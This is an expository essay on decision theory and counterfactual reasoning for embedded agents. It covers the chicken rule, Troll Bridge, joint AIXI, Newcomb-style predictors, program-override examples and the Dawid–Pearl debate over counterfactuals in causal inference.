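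Random exploration does not avoid the problem, since it differs from the chicken rule only in degree. Under the chicken rule, an agent takes an action if it has proved that it won't. Variants of the rule have it take the action if it gives the action probability zero, or a probability below epsilon. Under random exploration, it takes the action at random with probability epsilon. If the troll also punishes crossing at random, a similar proof shows that an exploring agent will refuse to cross. *Troll Bridge* adds, without giving the proof, that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then stop when it discovers the argument. An agent that learns only from experience, however, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

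One commenter argues that the agent is right not to cross. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent had better stay. The reply compares this to a chess player who rejects a move because only a terrible player would make it, and a terrible player would go on to lose. The player should not reason this way, because they may consider the move terrible only after rejecting it. The commenter's defense seems reasonable for an agent that needs proof before it acts, but less so for one that could accept a small risk.

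So dropping the chicken rule brings back spurious proofs, but keeping it leaves the agent vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski's subjective theory of counterfactuals might resolve this dilemma, because it allows an agent to value crossing highly even after proving that crossing is bad.

### A prior that rules nothing out

An agent can also give every action a positive probability through its prior beliefs, without taking any action at random. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. It treats its own actions as inputs from outside the environment, so it doesn't need to predict them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version called joint AIXI, which uses a single distribution to predict both its actions and what it observes.

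That distribution, the universal distribution, is a weighted average of a broad class of distributions that includes every computable one. Each distribution in the class has a positive weight, so every finite sequence of actions and observations has a positive probability and no conditional probability is 0/0.

Wyeth and Hutter show that giving every action some probability does not guarantee learning, even in what they call the simplest possible environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward equals its choice. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on this rule. Its probability for the correct reward repeatedly drops noticeably below 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Under AIXI's ordinary distribution, that probability stays above some fixed positive number.

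The likely reason is that joint AIXI treats actions as evidence, so a hypothesis that predicts the actions well gains weight even if it predicts the rewards badly. The troublesome action sequences cannot be computable, but joint AIXI's own actions may not be computable either, so Wyeth and Hutter analyze the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen the actions.

Normalizing the universal distribution gives a better result. Without normalization, the distribution can leave some probability unassigned, because a program may stop producing output. Normalization rescales the probabilities of the next symbol so that they sum to one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment in the broad class AIXI considers, for any sequence of actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

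They also leave open whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions, since it may never produce the sequences that cause the failure. Even the positive theorem covers only the rewards that follow the actions in the sequence. If an agent always chooses 0, the theorem does not guarantee that it will ever correctly predict the reward for choosing 1.

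### Rewards that depend on the agent's uncertainty

Accurate expectations may not be enough for an agent to choose well. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) divides an agent into a belief system and a decision system. The belief system compares options by their conditional expectations, which Hoang calls counterfactual, so it cannot compare them if it is certain of the decision. Hoang therefore assumes that the belief system gives every option a positive probability. This seems realistic because the decision system might change slightly between its last inspection and the moment of choice.

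Hoang proves that under this assumption, no agent can guarantee that it will choose the option its own belief system ranks highest. Suppose there are n closed boxes and a predictor who knows the agent's beliefs. The predictor puts a reward in the first box that the agent believes it has at most a 1/n chance of choosing, and leaves the others empty. Such a box must exist because the n probabilities sum to one.

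The belief system can work out which of the n boxes contains the reward, but it also assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to the decision system choosing an empty one. With ten boxes, it assigns a probability of at least 90 percent to the agent making a choice that is bad by the belief system's own estimates.

Every conditional expectation in this example is defined and correct. The difficulty arises because the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about its own choice. If the belief system had been confident that the agent would choose the winning box, the predictor would have put the reward in another one. Hoang explains that the theorem does not apply to AIXI because its framework does not allow rewards to depend on AIXI's uncertainty about its own decision. An agent that is part of its environment lacks this protection because something else in the environment could analyze it and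 use the result against it.

### A grain of uncertainty

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also study agents that predict their own actions. To find its best policy, such an agent has to consider policies that include actions it expects not to take. If it gives one of those actions probability zero, its prediction of what would follow is undefined, and so is the best policy. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by assuming a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. They point out that adding a completely random universe to the agent's hypotheses is enough to guarantee this.

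Giving every action some probability is enough to define its value, but an unlikely hypothesis may determine what that value is. Suppose an agent is almost certain that it lives in a universe where it always takes the $5 and gets $5. It gives the small remaining probability to a universe where its actions and payoffs are random. The agent can take the $10 only in the random universe, so its conditional expectation for taking the $10 depends entirely on the payoffs there.

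If the random universe pays $0, $5 or $10 with equal probability, taking the $10 has an expected payoff of $5. Adding $1 to the possible payoffs lowers this to $4, and the agent keeps taking the $5. Adding $20 instead raises it to $8.75, and the agent takes the $10. Neither set of payoffs is based on what taking the $10 would really bring.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions become accurate if the real universe is among its hypotheses. But this result applies only to histories that the real universe produces, so it does not cover actions the agent never takes. They also acknowledge that saying what would happen if an agent changed its behavior requires assumptions, including about whether other agents would change theirs.

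### Conditional probability as the basic notion

All of these methods avoid conditioning on an event of probability zero, but another approach is to allow it. In the 1950s, the philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each published axioms that take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Hájek's argument about the die that landed odd supports the same change.

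The axioms require, for example, that P(C | C) = 1 for any ordinary condition C, and that

P(B and C | D) = P(B | C and D) × P(C | D).

Suppose an agent is certain to take the $5, so that P(A = 10) = 0. Let q be the probability that it gets $10, rather than nothing, if A = 10. The multiplication rule requires only that q × 0 = 0, so q can have any value from 0 to 1, and the expected payoff from taking the $10, which is 10q, could be anything from $0 to $10.

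The axioms therefore allow the $10 to have a value without determining what it is. If a complete specification of the situation includes q, the value passes the first part of the two-part test. But it fails the second part, because models with different values of q imply the same distribution for everything observable. Taking conditional probability as basic then turns an undefined value into an unidentified one.

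Something else has to determine q. Logic is enough for Hájek's die. For the agent, the natural choice is the text of the universe program, which gives q = 1 if the program returns whatever the agent outputs. But getting q this way means substituting 10 for the agent's output, which the probability axioms do not require.

We also can't determine an untaken action's value by giving the action a small probability and letting that probability shrink to zero. In the cosmic-ray example, if the agent goes right only because of damage, the expected payoff from going right is −$100 at every positive probability, so the limit is also −$100. If it goes right only because of a coin flip, the limit is $10. The answer depends on how we take the limit, as it does with Myrvold's great circle.

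The approach may not help at all if the condition is logically impossible. Whether "this program outputs 10" is logically impossible depends on whether the laws of arithmetic count as logic. If they do, Popper's axioms give every statement probability 1 under that condition, so the agent would certainly get $10 and certainly get nothing. Rényi's axioms do not allow conditioning on an impossible event, so the value of taking the $10 would again be undefined.

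## Can the same untaken action be unidentified for an observer and undefined for the agent?

Yes, but only if the observer and the agent are asking different questions about the action. A value can be identified for one person and not for another, because they may have different data. Their data can't affect whether the value is defined, because the test for that already assumes a fully specified situation.

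Suppose a program chooses between $5 and $10 every day by sending a number along a wire to a machine, which then pays out. The program is deterministic and always sends 5. As with the universes "return A" and "return 5", an observer who has only the log can't tell whether the machine pays whatever number it receives or always pays $5.

What the machine pays for a 10 had a definite value all along, and the observer can identify it by overriding the program and sending a 10 along the wire. One override is enough if the machine works the same way every day.

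The agent is the program itself. Once it has proved from its source code that it returns 5, it can derive any payment from the supposition that it returns 10. More data would not help, because even if the agent learned that overriding its output to 10 had earned $10, "this program returns 10" would still contradict what it had proved.

The observer is better off because the two ask different questions, not because one knows more than the other. The observer asks what would happen if the output were set to 10, while the agent asks what would happen if the program returned 10. An observer who read the source code and supposed that the program returned 10 would reach the same contradiction as the agent, and the agent could ask what the machine would pay if the output were overridden.

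### A bonus for the simulation

The difference between the two questions is easy to miss with this machine, because installing another program that returns 10 would bring $10, and so does an override. But suppose the machine also simulates the installed program and pays a $100 bonus if the simulation returns 10.

```
Machine:
  payment = number on the wire
  if a simulation of the installed program returns 10, add 100 to payment
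  return payment
```

The payment now depends on the program as well as on the wire.

| | Wire carries 5 | Wire carries 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed program returns 5 | $5 | $10 |
| Installed program returns 10 | $105 | $110 |

An override brings $10, because the simulation still returns 5. Installing a program that returns 10 changes both the wire and the simulation, so it brings $110. (The machine would pay $105 if someone installed the new program and then overrode its output back to 5.)

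All four payments are well defined, but an observer who learns one of them may not be able to work out the others. If the observer overrode the wire every day for a year, the machine would pay $10 each time, just as a machine without the bonus would. The two machines would produce the same log and the same results from overrides, so the $110 would remain unidentified. To learn it, the observer would have to install a different program or read the machine's code.

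"Changing the program" can be ambiguous. If the machine simulates a copy of the program saved last year, installing a new program brings only $10. To get the bonus, someone would have to replace the saved copy too.

| Question | Payment | How an observer could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| What if someone set the wire to 10? | $10 | Override the wire for a day |
| What if someone installed a program that returns 10? | $110 | Install one for a day |
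| What if this same program, on the same input, returned 10? | No single value | No experiment could show it |

In the last row, the simulation has to return both 5 and 10. We can get a number by keeping the simulation at 5, which gives $10, or by changing it to 10, which gives $110. Either choice replaces the agent's question with one of the other two.

### Playing against a copy

Both the override and the new program make 10 look better than 5, so the agent could use either question to choose. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the two questions lead to opposite choices. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version in which two deterministic agents, who know they are identical, choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each agent's payoff is as follows.

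| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| This agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory varies one agent's action while holding the other's fixed. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is better by one point whatever p is. But two agents that run the same program must do the same thing, so each gets 2 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects.

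Soares and Fallenstein accept that each calculation is right for a particular task. Someone who can change one agent's code after the copying but before the agent acts should make that agent defect, while someone writing the program that both agents will run should make it cooperate.

Suppose the shared program defects, so that each agent gets 1. If an observer overrides one agent and makes it cooperate, that agent's payoff falls to 0, because the other agent still defects. However often the observer repeats this, cooperation will seem to lower an agent's payoff by 1. But if the shared program cooperated, each agent would get 2.

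Many decision theorists think an agent should defect even against a perfect copy, while Soares and Fallenstein think it should cooperate. The two sides agree on all the payoffs, so their dispute is about whether a choice is more like an override or a change to the shared program. A change to the shared program seems the better comparison, since an agent's choice is whatever its program returns and the copy runs the same program. But the comparison isn't exact, because choosing does not install a new program.

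Soares and Fallenstein add that the copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the other agent takes the same action 90 percent of the time, cooperating brings an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting brings 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

### The view from outside

Demski and Garrabrant suggest why such problems look easier to an outsider. Someone who poses the five-and-ten problem describes a universe, supplies an agent, and can try a different agent if that one does badly. The poser has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, "with a hole for the agent", which Demski and Garrabrant regard as most of the work. The agent can't assume this division, because it can't observe how the rest of the universe depends on its action.

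In the bonus machine example, an outsider also has to decide how big the hole is. Filling it with a 10 brings $10 if the hole contains only the wire, and $110 if it also contains the simulation. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, this universe has more than one piece shaped like the agent. They mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its control and less similar agents as less under its control, but they leave open how this would work.

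They also consider whether any correct counterfactuals exist, or whether people are fooling themselves by how they set up decision problems. They argue that even if counterfactuals are subjective, intelligent agents in the real world do something to make decisions, and we still don't understand what it is.

### Why determinism is not enough

Determinism alone does not explain the agent's contradiction. If it made the value of an untaken action undefined, then in a deterministic universe there would be no fact about how an untreated patient would have fared under treatment.

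Gallow (2023), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, explains that if the laws of nature are deterministic, two possible worlds that obey them can differ only if they began differently. Suppose a doctor in a deterministic world did not treat a patient. There are possible worlds in which the doctor did, but each either began differently or breaks one of those laws. David Lewis favored worlds with a small violation of the laws just before the choice, while others favor worlds with slightly different initial conditions. In either kind of world, the treated patient can have a definite outcome.

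A contradiction arises only if we hold fixed both the laws and the complete initial conditions. Similarly, if a deterministic program returns 5 on a given input, it may still return 10 on a different input, a different program may return 10 on the same input, and a faulty computer may send 10 instead of 5. But the same program, run correctly on the same input, can't return 10.

Gallow finds both kinds of world unsatisfactory, because neither the laws nor the beginning of the universe seems to depend on what anyone chooses now. If we say they do depend on it, causal decision theory can give bad advice. Suppose you are certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c, and you have to take one of two bets.

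| | Initial conditions were c | Initial conditions were not c |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is clearly better. But suppose the initial conditions would have been different if you had chosen differently. If you take bet A and get $10, bet B would have paid $11. If you take bet B and get $1, bet A would have paid nothing. Bet B pays a dollar more than bet A in both cases, so causal decision theory recommends it.

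Gallow solves this by holding fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. Your choice of bet does not influence the initial conditions, so in a causal model that contains both, changing the choice leaves the initial conditions at c. Bet B would therefore have brought $1. A separate model of the choice and the laws implies that the laws would have held too.

Gallow does not allow a single model to contain the choice, the laws and the initial conditions, because the laws and initial conditions together determine the choice. The three can't vary independently, just as a patient's temperature in Celsius can't vary independently of the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been the same if the choice had been different. If the two bets were about whether both would have been the same, Gallow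 would not be sure which one to take.

In the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this gap. Suppose one deal pays you $1 if the laws hold and costs you $1 if they don't, and another deal does the same for the initial conditions. If you are confident about both, Gallow's theory tells you to accept each deal. It would be strange if you could not also accept a single deal that paid the sum of the two, but Gallow's theory can't evaluate that deal. (Schwarz's figures for the combined deal are $2, $1 and $0, but the separate deals add up to $2, $0 and −$2. The objection works with the corrected figures.)

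Gallow replied in the comments that two reasonable bets can combine into an unreasonable one. Suppose you take a bet by flipping a coin. It is reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the coin doesn't land heads, or for one that pays $1 if it doesn't land tails. But it would be foolish to buy a bet that pays only if the coin lands neither heads nor tails.

This is true, but it doesn't quite answer Schwarz. The foolish bet pays only if both conditions hold, whereas Schwarz's deal pays the sum of two separate deals. Together, the two coin bets cost $1 and always pay $1, so the combination is still fair.

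Schwarz seems to have found a gap in the theory, but it matters only for unusual questions. We can ask how a patient would have fared under treatment without holding fixed the laws of physics and the complete initial state of the universe. An agent that reasons from its source code is more likely to run into the problem, because it can know its whole program and input.

### Values that no data could settle

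The two-part test allows a value to exist even if nobody could ever learn it. Some people would call such a value meaningless, and therefore undefined. The best-known criticism of this kind comes from the statistician Philip Dawid. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he points out that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check assumptions about them, even though a study's conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

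The criticism applies most clearly to the joint distribution of a person's two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1). Suppose that in a trial, 50 percent of people with headaches recover within an hour without aspirin and 70 percent with it. Two very different populations would produce these results.

| | Aspirin never prevents recovery | Aspirin sometimes prevents recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50% | 20% |
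| Recover only with aspirin | 20% | 50% |
| Recover only without aspirin | 0% | 30% |
| Don't recover either way | 30% | 0% |

Suppose aspirin raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in each of two populations. In one, it helps 20 percent of people and harms no one. In the other, it helps 50 percent and prevents 30 percent from recovering. Even a randomized trial of unlimited size could not distinguish these two cases, because nobody both takes aspirin and goes without it for the same headache.

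Under the two-part test, the share of people that aspirin helps is well defined but unidentified. Each population is consistent and has exactly one value for the share. The case of an unchanged program that returns 10 is different, because no consistent model contains a program that returns both 10 and 5 on the same input.

Dawid prefers a theory that does not use the share. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), a person with a headache compares two probability distributions for a single outcome, one for taking aspirin and one for not taking it. A trial can estimate both, and the person needs nothing else to decide. In a talk the same year, *Causal Inference Isn’t What You Think It Is*, Dawid gave the average ratio of the two potential outcomes as another quantity that trials cannot estimate. Suppose half of all headaches last one hour and half last two, with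 or without a drug. The average ratio is 1 if the drug never changes how long a headache lasts, but 1.25 if it doubles the short headaches and halves the long ones.

Dawid calls the two distributions hypothetical, not counterfactual, because they describe what would happen in a new case. The values of most untaken actions are hypothetical in this sense. The clinic could leave its next severe patient untreated, though this would be unethical, and an engineer could override the wire or install another program tomorrow. But the effect of a drug on patients who would survive with or without it is not hypothetical in this sense, because whether a patient belongs to this group depends on both potential outcomes.

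Another of Dawid's objections concerns chance. As the philosopher Hanti Lin explains it, a treatment in an indeterministic world might or might not cure a patient, so there is no single result the patient would have had, although the chance of a cure could still have a single value. Determinism would therefore help to give each patient's untaken treatment a definite outcome, even though it seemed to threaten the value of the agent's untaken action.

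Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that counterfactuals are no less empirical than scientific laws. If a current of 2 amperes through a resistor requires 10 volts, Ohm's law implies that 3 amperes would have required 15 volts. Anyone can test the law, even though both currents cannot pass through the resistor at the same time. Pearl also argues that an untestable assumption is harmless if the conclusions drawn from it have no practical consequences, and that any practical consequences they do have provide a test.

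For example, someone whose headache has gone might ask whether aspirin was responsible. Among people who took aspirin and recovered, the probability that it was is 20/70, or 29 percent, in the population where aspirin never prevents recovery, and 50/70, or 71 percent, in the other. Pearl suggests following the same people through several headaches, some with aspirin and some without. This could distinguish the two populations if each person always responds in the same way, which Pearl considers testable in principle. That may be reasonable for headaches, but researchers can't repeat the experiment when the outcome is death.

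Dawid also appeals to Jeffreys's Law, the principle that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can distinguish them. Pearl answers that the sensible version of this principle is just the requirement of identifiability. It restricts the questions that researchers can answer with their data, but gives them no reason to reject a model that contains unobservable quantities. He compares giving up counterfactuals for safety's sake to banning division so that nobody can divide by zero.

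Both sides claim support from Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to falsify their theories. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), Dawid uses it to argue for an approach without metaphysical additions. Pearl takes it to permit bold models as long as scientists test their predictions.

Richardson and Robins (2023) take a middle position in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*. They keep potential outcomes but make assumptions only about what happens under one intervention at a time, so they don't have to say how Y(0) and Y(1) are related. Like Dawid, they object to untestable assumptions, including the common assumption in Pearl's structural models that the background variables in different equations are independent. That assumption can make a quantity identifiable even though no randomized experiment on the observed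 variables could reveal it. They also restate Dawid's theory in a form that matches their own. Researchers can therefore use potential outcomes to study average effects without deciding whether there is a fact about how many people a treatment helps.
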